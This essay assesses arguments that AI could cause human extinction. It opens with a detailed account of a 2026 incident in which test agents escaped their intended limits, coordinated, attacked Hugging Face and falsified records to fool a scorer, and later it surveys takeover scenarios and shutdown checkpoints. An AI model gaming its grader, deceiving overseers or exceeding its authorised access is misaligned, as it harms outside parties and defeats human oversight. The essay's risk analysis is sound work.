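In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well a large group of AI agents could hack. The agents gained access that OpenAI had not meant them to have, and used it to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is relevant to several of the argument's premises, and we can learn more from it about power-seeking in trained systems than from a theorem about random goals.

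### What happened

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. From 7 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on it, separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them contacted one another and that about 700 of these joined the attack. The three investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

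According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were online by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI began investigating only on 19 July, after an alert about its own systems, and found the next day that the agents were its own, nine days after the break-in. It had missed earlier signs, as agents had been leaving one another messages since May. OpenAI later acknowledged that staff had traced an alert on 27 June to agents doing this during the same test, but had advised that the run did not need to stop.

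The damage was limited. The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained some credentials and internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers, and nobody was hurt.

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scorer for their test worked. OpenAI had at first thought that they were stealing answers. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had a method that produced the right answer to any task. But they had read that the scorer would also check how they got the answer, so they spent days trying to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first day and received full marks.

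### What Woodward and Cotra made of it

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, denied that the agents had run amok. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. He thought it had cheated at its task rather than gone rogue. Woodward said this on 22 July, five weeks before the investigators published their findings, which partly support him. The agents were not rebelling, since they were still trying to pass the test, but they had not done what they were asked. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the intended flaw, and one agent noted in its reasoning that the user "only authorizes target server". In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, more precisely accepted the word "rogue" if it meant behavior far beyond what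 OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had malicious goals of its own.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the incident a major warning shot. She had expected that a few agents had escaped separately. She was surprised by how many agents took part, how much they communicated (more than 70,000 messages and files), and how hard they tried to falsify the records of their own actions. She was also surprised that they were mostly after the scorer rather than the answers, and that some risked failing their own tasks to help the others. She wrote that this felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier.

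That figure is Cotra's judgement of how far agents had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not a probability or a measure of harm. The second half of the distance could be much harder than the first. In the takeover she has in mind, agents would set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, influence the training of later models and gradually gain control of the company, by which time governments and armies might depend on its systems. Her six-month forecast, made in late August, covers only the first step, which she thinks the best agents will probably be capable of by then.

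Woodward was describing the agents' goal, and Cotra was mostly describing the means they would use to reach it. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an AI with a narrow goal can use very broad means. Whether a narrow goal is reassuring depends on what limits the agent's means when that goal is hard to reach.

### Weighing the incident against each premise

At the start of 2026, we could have asked how likely it was that a leading company's agents would attack an outsider within the year without being told to. The figures below are the author's own illustrations, and readers can substitute their own. In the rows for premises 2 to 5, both columns assume that somebody builds a superintelligence.

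| Premise | Chance of such an incident if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Superintelligence comes soon | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 2. Its goals conflict with human survival | 66% | 55% | 1.2 |
| 3. It seeks power | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| 4. It can defeat humanity | 62% | 56% | 1.1 |
| 5. Everyone then dies | 60% | 60% | 1 |

The first ratio is above 1 because hundreds of agents divided up a difficult project and kept it going for days. It isn't higher because skill at hacking, like skill at mathematics, may not extend to other work. For example, Wijk and colleagues had too much material to investigate without using GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read it, and they found that these agents made errors and misjudgments that a reasonable human researcher would mostly have avoided.

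For premise 2, we have to separate two claims. The first is that training produced behavior OpenAI did not intend, and the evidence for this is overwhelming. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that agents had earned reward for tampering with the systems around them and for contacting one another without permission. Attempts to probe those systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication both became more common during training.

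There is almost no evidence for the second claim, that the agents had lasting goals hostile to humans. Wijk and colleagues had their AI assistants classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, though they had no time to check the results carefully. Agents could have more than one reason, and the assistants classified 97 as joining to get information about the scorer or access to it, 89 to get solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 to help their peers. None of the categories was hostility to people. A few agents held back on moral grounds. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it would amount to manipulating a real person.

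There were signs of indifference, however. The investigators' search found at most six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none of the six did so. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task and reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Yudkowsky and Soares expect this kind of indifference from a superintelligence, but here it concerned a company's computers, and we can't infer that the same agent would be indifferent to people's lives. The result also resembles an earlier finding by Højmark and colleagues that copies of o3 followed their grader over their developers. A reader who has already raised the probability of premise 2 from 30% to 39% on that evidence should not count the overlap again. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises the 39% to about 44%.

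Premise 3 gains the most support from the attack. Of the 100 agents, 66 were interested in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, and 44 were exploring in case something useful turned up. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ajeya Cotra said that the agents did many things for "broad, opportunistic, instrumental convergence-type reasons", without a specific account of how the access would help them cheat. A critic can answer that training had directly rewarded some of these habits, so they need not come from reasoning about what is useful for a goal. Cotra replies that training can't have rewarded the whole plan, since the agents never attacked Hugging Face in training.

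Other details fit less well with the catastrophic version of premise 3. An agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems would lead it to the machines that ran the test. It seems to have lost interest in the attack when other agents found no such connection, whereas an agent that wanted power for general use would have had reason to stay. Some agents also gave up their own runs to benefit the group, although survival is the best-known convergent goal. They did so partly because many of them thought they had already failed. One that still had a large budget judged its own prospects to be "already near zero" and concluded that sacrifice was rational. But their behavior does suggest that we shouldn't expect every AI to protect itself first, because an agent can be expendable when others share its goal.

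The incident provides little evidence about premise 4, because the agents were far from superintelligent and Hugging Face's staff and software did stop them. It slightly weakens the hope that AI systems would keep one another in check, because over 90% of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for some hours before the attack joined in. As for premise 5, the agents weren't trying to harm anyone, and nothing they did helps us judge whether people would survive a takeover.

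### A small extinction event, or nothing at all

Human extinction requires AI goals that leave no room for people, the means to reach everyone, and the failure of every attempt to stop it. We saw none of these in the July attack, so it is a mistake to extrapolate from agents attacking one company to stronger agents attacking a hundred and eventually killing everyone.

Multiplying the ratios in the table is a more sophisticated form of the same mistake. The product is almost 4, which would mean that the odds of extinction had quadrupled, but the same few facts lie behind all the ratios, so multiplying them counts those facts repeatedly. An incident that was fairly likely anyway can also raise the probability of extinction only so far. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence soon and a 10% chance of extinction. On the figures for premise 1, the incident had a 50%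 chance of happening. Out of 1,000 possible futures, then, 100 end in extinction and 500 include the incident. Even if the incident occurs in all 100 of the futures that end in extinction, seeing it can raise the probability of extinction only to 100 in 500, or 20%. The true increase should be much smaller, because the incident was far from certain even in those futures.

Dismissing the incident because nobody was hurt would be the opposite mistake. The agents were looking for information about a scorer and had no reason to hurt anyone, so the lack of casualties is not as reassuring as a failed attempt to hurt people would have been. Hobbhahn thought OpenAI was lucky that the agents had broken into another AI company and not harmed ordinary people. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained in July that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the incident implied.

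Some laws make this mistake too. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that California and New York require AI companies to disclose a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose this one. Such a threshold may be reasonable for compensating victims, but it will exclude most of the evidence about premises 2 and 3, which concerns what agents try to do rather than how much damage they cause.

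Others dismissed the incident as marketing. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*) that OpenAI's announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He may be right about the announcement, but Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew OpenAI was responsible.

### Facts that would change its weight

Nearly all of the 700 attackers ran on the same model and faced the same kind of test, so they tended to make the same choices. The incident is therefore evidence about one or two models in one situation, not 700 independent pieces of evidence. It would be stronger evidence if models from several companies had behaved this way, and there is some evidence of this. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehavior across all the major AI companies, though none that it describes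 approaches this scale. OpenAI's agents had also already attacked RubyGems in May, as Willison (2026) noted in September.

The situation was also unusual. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. If agents attack outsiders only when a task is impossible, developers can remove many of the impossible tasks and give agents a way to stop. The incident would then be weaker evidence about superintelligence in general, but still relevant, because people will ask a superintelligence to do things that turn out to be impossible. It would have been much stronger evidence if agents with solvable tasks had joined just as readily.

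The motive would look worse if the agents had kept expanding their access after they thought their scores were safe, or had tried to hide from people. They falsified records to deceive an automated scorer, but only rarely considered how to keep people from noticing. Cotra concludes that if they had cared about being discovered, we might know much less about what they did, so the next such incident could be more serious and leave weaker evidence.

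The most important question for premise 2 is whether the behavior persists when conditions change. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, giving models the instructions and software that its customers use could reduce their tendency to break into systems outside the task by more than 99%. This suggests that the behavior is a habit that depends heavily on context, not a fixed goal. But if 10% of runs had gone wrong before, a hundredfold reduction would still leave one in a thousand going wrong, and companies run agents many millions of times. The July attackers' project also continued without them. On 19 July, other agents running on a different model found material the attackers had left behind and used it to regain control of some of OpenAI's systems.

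Researchers could learn more by giving the main model other impossible tasks, or by training the behavior away and checking whether it came back. But OpenAI has shut the model down and blocked even its own researchers from using it. Cotra understands the legal and public pressure to do so but thinks it is a loss, because these experiments could show whether the agents had a bad habit or a bad goal.

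## Decide how detailed a mechanism must be

Even if OpenAI had kept its model running and shown that the July attackers had a bad goal, not just a bad habit, a critic could still ask how an AI with such a goal would kill eight billion people. Coxon has found this hard to answer, admitting in a post quoted in ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Whether that counts against him depends on how much detail his conclusion needs.

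### What Marcus and Ball object to

Marcus's version of the question is hard to evade because he grants so much before asking it. In his September post, he tells readers to suppose that machines were superintelligent, were trying to take over the world, and couldn't simply be unplugged. He thinks superintelligence will presumably come eventually, but he doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over, now or any time soon. Even if all this were true, he says, somebody would still have to explain how motive and intelligence would lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species". These concessions leave only premises 4 and 5 in dispute.

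He also gives reasons to doubt that the people making the prediction could explain it. He thinks they underestimate humanity and seem to know "not the slightest thing about how war works", although they imagine what amounts to a war between humans and machines. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt so far, but finds its account of how extinction would happen weak and unconvincing.

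Marcus reached that judgement a year earlier, in a review for the *Times Literary Supplement* that took the book's details seriously. His advice in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, a short note about the review, was "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." He still expects AI to cause deaths and wants more regulation, according to *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026).

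In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall agrees that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields it would come from, and asks where they get their probabilities. Their lack of expertise is a good reason not to take Hubinger's 10% on trust. But epidemiologists and generals have no experience of superintelligence either, so we can't settle the matter by asking them instead.

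In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay published in Prospect in October 2026, Ball is more concerned with where the claim comes from. He observes that Coxon and Hubinger told the public nothing new, since Bostrom and others had issued the same warning years before. He adds that journalists hardly asked what the two men's claims rested on, assuming that AI's makers must know best. He thinks the real counter-argument is about "the framing", not probabilities. In his view, the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, helped by a long history of stories about intelligent machines.

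If Ball is right, we can easily picture a machine uprising because novels and films have pictured it for us, so that ease is poor evidence that one will happen. But a claim's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Ball himself mentions Hinton, who left Google to speak more freely and called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". Ball's essay is a good reason to ask for a mechanism, but it doesn't settle what to conclude if the answer is poor.

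We can treat the lack of a convincing mechanism as evidence and weigh it like any other. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone. The reader also thinks that if AI will kill everyone, there is a 60% chance that nobody could yet explain convincingly how, because the method might depend on technology that people haven't invented. If AI won't kill everyone, the reader puts the chance that nobody could explain how at 90%. The likelihood ratio is 60/90, or two-thirds, so the lack of a mechanism lowers the odds from 1 to 4 to 1 to 6, and the probability from 20% to about 14%. The drop would be much larger for a reader who thought that any workable method should be obvious by now.

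### Losing to a stronger chess player

Defenders usually reply that you can know you will lose to a much stronger chess player without knowing which moves will beat you. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares generalize this into a distinction between hard calls and easy calls, which Adler explains in his review of the book. A hard call depends on small details that nobody could know in advance, while an easy call concerns an outcome that is the same whatever the path. For example, nobody can predict how each molecule in a glass of water will move, but an ice cube in it will melt. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't claim to know the steps by which a superintelligence would kill us.

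The reply is correct about chess. Chess organisations give players Elo ratings, and a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. There are no moves in this formula. It can do without them because the ratings summarize the results of a great many games, all of which had the same rules and started with equal forces, and in all of which each player was trying to beat the other.

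No such record of games supports the extinction argument. *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (Linch, February 2026) listed chess, Go, StarCraft and weather forecasting as tasks at which AI was better than the best humans. We could now add some kinds of research mathematics. But there is no rating for overthrowing governments, since no AI has tried it, and the opponent would be all of humanity, using its own AI tools, rather than a single player.

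The sides wouldn't start with equal forces either, because people control the power stations, armies and chip factories. A grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a much weaker player. Chess players know roughly how much extra skill makes up for a missing queen because they have played many such games, but nobody knows how much extra intelligence an AI would need to make up for not having an army.

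Fixed rules also help a chess program become strong, because it can learn by playing against itself without observing the world. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's objection that every intelligent system solves some problems better than others and needs knowledge "attainable only by observation and experimentation". Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will exceed us. He says his argument requires nothing more complicated. He adds that AI abilities tend to rise together, so the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

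This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that AI will become more intelligent than people, and the correlation between abilities is some evidence that its lead would extend to conflict. It is a weaker answer to the point about experiments, because even a superintelligence would have to wait for laboratory results. But defence is harder without fixed rules. A chess player knows every move the opponent is allowed to make, while people fighting a superintelligence might not recognise an attack until it had succeeded.

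The chess analogy also assumes an opponent. Stockfish tries to beat you because its programmers built it to win. Whether a superintelligence would oppose us at all is the subject of premises 2 and 3, so a person who doubts those premises has no reason to be persuaded by the analogy. At best, it supports premise 4, that we would lose. It doesn't support premise 5, that nobody would survive losing, because a checkmated player often has several pieces left on the board.

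The chess reply therefore works against a critic who accepts that a hostile AI would be far better than humanity at conflict but still insists on hearing the exact moves. It answers part of Marcus's question, since he grants the AI's hostility and intelligence for the sake of argument. Defenders would also need to show that this intelligence would outweigh humanity's head start, and that the AI would leave nobody alive if it won.

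### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares do tell a story, in a part of their book titled "One Extinction Scenario". According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the main characters are Galvanic, an AI company, and Sable, the reasoning model it has just finished training. Sable gets copies of itself out of the company's control and quietly acquires money and human helpers. It later releases an engineered disease that leaves a weakened humanity dependent on AI. Once machines can run the economy by themselves, Sable no longer needs people, and nobody survives.

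The two authors offer the Sable story as an illustration, so its details can change without changing the claim it illustrates. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* accompanies a video version of the story. The video's makers changed several things and explained why.

Other people judged the book partly by its story. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* called it a blend of "third-rate sci-fi", poor technical analysis and worse geopolitics. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments he had heard were "sci-fi". Calling an argument sci-fi is a complaint about its genre. A useful critic would name a step that fails, for example by arguing that Galvanic would notice the missing copies, or that no disease could do what the plot requires.

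But if defenders answer every such criticism by saying that the story was only an illustration, no criticism of any story can count against the claim. Collier objects that the details matter because different stories of takeover call for different research and different policies. If everything else depends on the escape from Galvanic, governments should worry most about computer security. If it depends on the disease, they should stockpile protective equipment and watch the laboratories that make DNA to order.

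### Five kinds of omnicide

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who later turned to AI safety, wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) specifically for people who ask "But how?" They define *omnicide* as an event that kills all or almost all humans.

The first question in their decision tree is whether anyone intended to kill. If nobody did, the omnicide is unintentional. If somebody did, the next question is whether the intention belonged to a state, another institution, a small group of individuals, or an AI. A case that fits several categories goes into the earliest one. They tell one story for each category.

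| Who intends to kill | What happens | Who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A machine economy takes over the farmland | Most of the people still alive |
| States | Automated border defences escalate into a world war | Almost everyone |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases pathogens | Most people |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse a global attack in simulated worlds | Most people or everyone |
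| An AI | AI rulers who no longer need people use them as raw material | Everyone |

The unintentional story is the least like a film. Language models take over business correspondence in 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. People befriend the robots, and some countries grant them legal rights. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon do almost everything better than people. They become the main producers and consumers, and AI politicians win elections, so people lose their jobs and their political power. Covering land with solar panels then pays better than farming it. Food runs short, and machines kill the people who protest violently. Most of the remaining people starve within a few years of the end of agriculture.

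The story is an answer to "But how?" that involves no secret plot or sudden attack. But it depends on many governments granting rights and votes to machines and then letting their own citizens starve. Critch and Tsimerman don't estimate how likely any of their five stories is. They present them all as possibilities that people can work to avoid.

The five categories are exhaustive, but only as a matter of logic. Either somebody intended to kill or nobody did, and any intention must belong to someone or something. Similarly, a burglar must enter a bank vault through the door, the walls, the floor or the ceiling, and that list is complete even if the burglar can't get through any of them. The list is still useful to the bank's security staff, who can see from it that a stronger door won't be enough. Critch and Tsimerman make the same point about human survival, which requires blocking all five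 pathways.

The number of categories isn't evidence of how likely extinction is, either. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort the dangers of AI by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, which arise when AI changes a whole society. They cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented risks, many of which didn't fit neatly into one category. Someone who gave each category a 1% chance of killing everyone would estimate a total risk of about 5% using Critch and Tsimerman's list and about 3% using Grey and Segerie's, though the world would be the same in both cases.

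Three of Critch and Tsimerman's five categories also begin with people who want to kill other people. These could occur even if every AI were perfectly obedient, so they don't support premise 2. Only the story about an AI's own intentions clearly ends with everyone dead. The other stories end, or may end, with a few survivors, which Critch and Tsimerman's definition of omnicide allows but premise 5 does not.

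### Why detail cuts both ways

A detailed story is easier to criticise than a general claim because it contains more claims that could be wrong. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about an AI's own intentions, companies start selling AI that is superhuman at all essential economic work by late 2026. That date looks too early, since even Claude Fable 5.2 fell short of human professionals on most of the Remote Labor Index in November. But a wrong date isn't enough to reject the whole story, because the rest could still happen ten years later.

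Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with a more elaborate example. He quotes an ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander wrote with the forecasting group AI Futures Project. An AI spends about three months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread silently, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Pinker then reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three.

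Those odds belong to the general claim, and the story is far less likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone, and that one in twenty of the ways it could happen resembles this ending:

P(AI kills everyone) = 20%

P(AI kills everyone in roughly this way) = 20% × 5% = 1%

The second figure cannot be higher than the first, because AI kills everyone in every future where the story comes true. If Pinker proved that the story could not come true, and people survived in all the futures where it would have happened, the first figure would fall only from 20% to 19%.

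A criticism lowers the estimate much more when it applies to many stories at once. Suppose 15 of the 20 percentage points depend on an engineered disease, and biologists show that no disease could kill everyone. If the AI has no other method in those futures, the total falls to 5%. If it finds another method half the time, the total is 12.5%. The argument is therefore weakened only slightly if one story relies on an implausible chemical spray, but seriously if nothing could reach all the survivors, since most of the other stories also require reaching them.

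Adding detail to a story makes it less probable but often more convincing. In a study published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people. They asked others about an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowned more than a thousand people. The second group gave higher estimates, even though any such flood in California would also be a flood in North America. Once people have a cause in mind, they find the result easier to imagine.

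Sable may have the same effect on readers of the book. They may finish it more frightened without having learned anything about the probability of extinction. But anyone who had thought software could not conceivably kill people has learned something, and should raise their estimate.

### Three standards

People who ask "But how?" may want any of three things, and an answer that satisfies one of them may not satisfy the others.

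| Standard | What it requires | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| A possible route | A causal story in which no step is known to be impossible | "AI could kill everyone" |
| A route that survives expert criticism | Specialists in each step have tried to break it and failed | "We should defend against this in particular" |
| A route with estimated probabilities | A figure for each step, with reasons | "AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone", or "it will by default" |

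A possible route is enough to refute the claim that extinction by AI makes no sense, and to justify looking further. The stories of Sable and of the machine economy probably meet this standard. But the standard is low, because a route that looks possible may not survive expert criticism. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists found that cosmic rays had been producing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying any planets or stars.

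Marcus wants a route that would survive such criticism, which is why he complains that the people predicting extinction don't understand war. To provide one, defenders would have to show the relevant steps to virologists, soldiers and engineers and publish their responses, as RAND researchers have begun to do for nuclear war and engineered disease. Defenders have one legitimate excuse for vagueness, since a terrorist might be able to use a plan detailed enough for a virologist to check. But governments already have weapons designs checked in secret, and reviewers could report that a route had survived their criticism without describing it. A superintelligence might also find a route that no specialist had thought of. That possibility should make us less confident that we are safe, but governments can't use it to decide what to defend against.

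The default-destructive assumption needs probabilities, and so does Hubinger's figure of more than 10%. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects that the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares is "a speculative hypothesis" and not "a demonstrated probability". Cowen raises much the same objection when he asks for a formal model. Defenders don't have to assign a probability to every move Sable makes to answer it. An Elo rating, which is calculated from recorded games, gives a probability of winning without predicting any moves. A general argument about superintelligence could do the same if it had other evidence in place of the recorded games, such as trials in which AI systems attack well-defended targets from a position of weakness.

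Critics who give figures need reasons for them too. A critic who finds a flaw in every published story can fairly say that nobody has shown extinction to be likely. But putting its probability below one in a thousand would require explaining what would stop an AI that people had never fought before, and how reliable that safeguard would be.

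## Test whether AI could defeat humanity and whether everyone would die

Critics have proposed several things that might stop such an AI: it would depend on people to keep the electricity on, it would face other AI systems, and people might notice the danger in time to switch it off. Some of these could prevent an AI from defeating humanity, which bears on premise 4. Others could at most give a victorious AI a reason to let people live, which bears on premise 5.

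### Why a superintelligence might win

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual case for premise 4. A superintelligence would by definition plan, persuade and spot patterns better than people, and it would think much faster, so it could foresee our attempts to control it and prepare for them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI systems can copy themselves, so they could also come to outnumber us.

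An example with invented figures shows how much work many fast copies of a model could do. Suppose a company can run a million copies, each working ten times as fast as a person. The copies never sleep, so each works 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for a person. Together they do the work of about 44 million people, and no copy needs separate training.

All of this work happens inside computers, so the AI would need some way to affect the outside world. Rendall and colleagues write that it could break into critical systems, steal secrets and use them as leverage, or persuade people to leave it running. They also cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its own code and engineering instructions to governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. This is one of the more believable routes, because states already compete for such advantages and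 only one of them has to accept.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could do everything people attribute to it. For example, some analysts fear that AI will help one country find and destroy another's missile submarines, but Fearon argues that countermeasures could prevent this. Rendall and colleagues reply that people speculating about what a superintelligence could do might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

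The comparison with gorillas is a good reason for uncertainty. A gorilla that had never seen a rifle would be wrong to feel safe, but it would also have no reason to believe that rifles exist. Gorillas also lived alongside people for a very long time before they had much to fear from us. Human brains changed little over the last few thousand years, while our tools, numbers and organisation changed enormously. A superintelligence would still have to acquire such things, though it might do so much faster than we did.

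### Intelligence and power

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case against premise 4, and bases it on this distinction. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people learned to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and deny that it follows automatically from intelligence. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish explains that people who worry about superintelligence treat a more capable model as a more powerful one, so they concentrate on keeping control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor look instead at the institutions, incentives and rules that determine what people let a model do.

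Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that many of the limits on an AI's power "are (and should be) external" to it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Similarly, a lawyer can't appear in court without a licence, however brilliant they are. They also think that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They have in mind methods engineers already use for other dangerous systems, such as restricting access, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

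This argument explains very well why AI's profits have lagged behind its abilities. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first, but objects that it doesn't follow that AI will resemble past technologies. The argument is also less reassuring about an AI that is trying to gain power, because most of the external limits consist of other people and other software. For example, a bank clerk has to approve a payment, or a server has to accept a password, but an AI may be able to deceive the clerk and steal the password. The agents in OpenAI's July test got internet access even though OpenAI had decided they would have none. But Hugging Face shut them out two days after they broke in, so external limits can still stop present AI when somebody enforces them.

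Narayanan and Kapoor make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't reward enormous amounts of calculation, so good forecasters can already get nearly everything useful from the available data.

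Rendall and colleagues cite *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues. An AI could be more persuasive than an expert and still fail to get a technician to hand over a data centre, so the prediction about self-interest may still hold. That prediction matters more to premise 4 than the one about elections, because an AI without hands would have to rely heavily on persuasion to turn its intelligence into power.

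Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence concerns premise 1. They consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on how it is defined, and they don't try to describe what might come after the world of advanced AI that they expect. They write that if they are mistaken, they will probably be "wrong wholesale". Someone who grants that a superintelligence exists has therefore set aside a large part of their case. The rest is still useful, because premise 4 is much less likely to be true of an AI with few permissions and watchful operators than of one that already runs banks, factories and armies, and people will decide which of these they build.

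### Points at which people could step in

Two years earlier, four AI researchers had argued in the magazine *Noema* that people would get many such decisions. In *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues examined how one species drives another to extinction by competing for the same resources, hunting it, or changing the environment so that it can't survive. They found that AI was doing none of these. People supply its resources. It could kill large numbers of us only if it controlled weapons, which governments would first have to automate. It could alter the climate only if people first expanded industry. Each of these changes would give us a visible warning and a chance to intervene. Richards and colleagues accept that extinction is possible, but think it extremely unlikely.

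They also object to the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants probably helped cause a mass extinction that destroyed three-quarters of all species, many of them likely more intelligent than plants. The example shows that intelligence doesn't decide these events, but it is hard to use as reassurance because the plants had this effect without planning anything.

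Swoboda and colleagues stated the checkpoints argument as explicit premises to test it. They list five decisions: whether to build a superintelligence, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether to switch it off. Only the first comes before the superintelligence exists, and they think it is the only promising checkpoint.

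They argue that once the system exists, it could earn money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion and hack into weapons. It could store copies of itself in many places and make itself so essential to power grids that switching it off would hurt us. In 2016, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt asked whether people wouldn't notice that an AI was trying to exterminate them and then turn off the computers. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he was worried about people misusing it.

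Swoboda and colleagues are right that switching off a superintelligence could be far harder than Schmidt imagined. But they rely heavily on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. If we define it as something that can outwit us at every checkpoint, then it will outwit us by definition, and the argument depends on whether anyone could build such a thing. They also infer that it could probably acquire resources "without human assistance", but their examples are trading on markets and manipulating people, both of which still rely on people to do physical work such as mining copper and repairing cables.

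The first checkpoint is the decision whether to build the system. Pinker's advice for dealing with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues answer that people would have to recognise the danger beforehand, and that everyone able to build the system would have to refrain. New abilities often surprise developers, and competition gives them reason to play down the risks. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023.

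The willingness to slow down has grown since then. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This is good evidence that people inside the companies would like the option of stopping but don't yet have it. Recognising a loss of control is also a problem. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that governments have no common framework for analysing such an event and that experts disagree about the best warning signs. For example, OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but saw no need to stop the run.

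A long list of checkpoints can also make us feel safer than we are. Suppose there are five, each with a 50% chance of stopping a dangerous AI. If they fail independently, the AI gets past all five about 3% of the time. But if they all depend on people recognising the danger, and people miss it half the time, the AI may get past all five 50% of the time.

We should count the first checkpoint only once. If people decide not to build a superintelligence, premise 1 is false, but premise 4 is unaffected because it concerns what happens if they do build one. The later checkpoints lower the probability of premise 4, especially if people act before the AI has become hard to remove.

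### An AI that needs people

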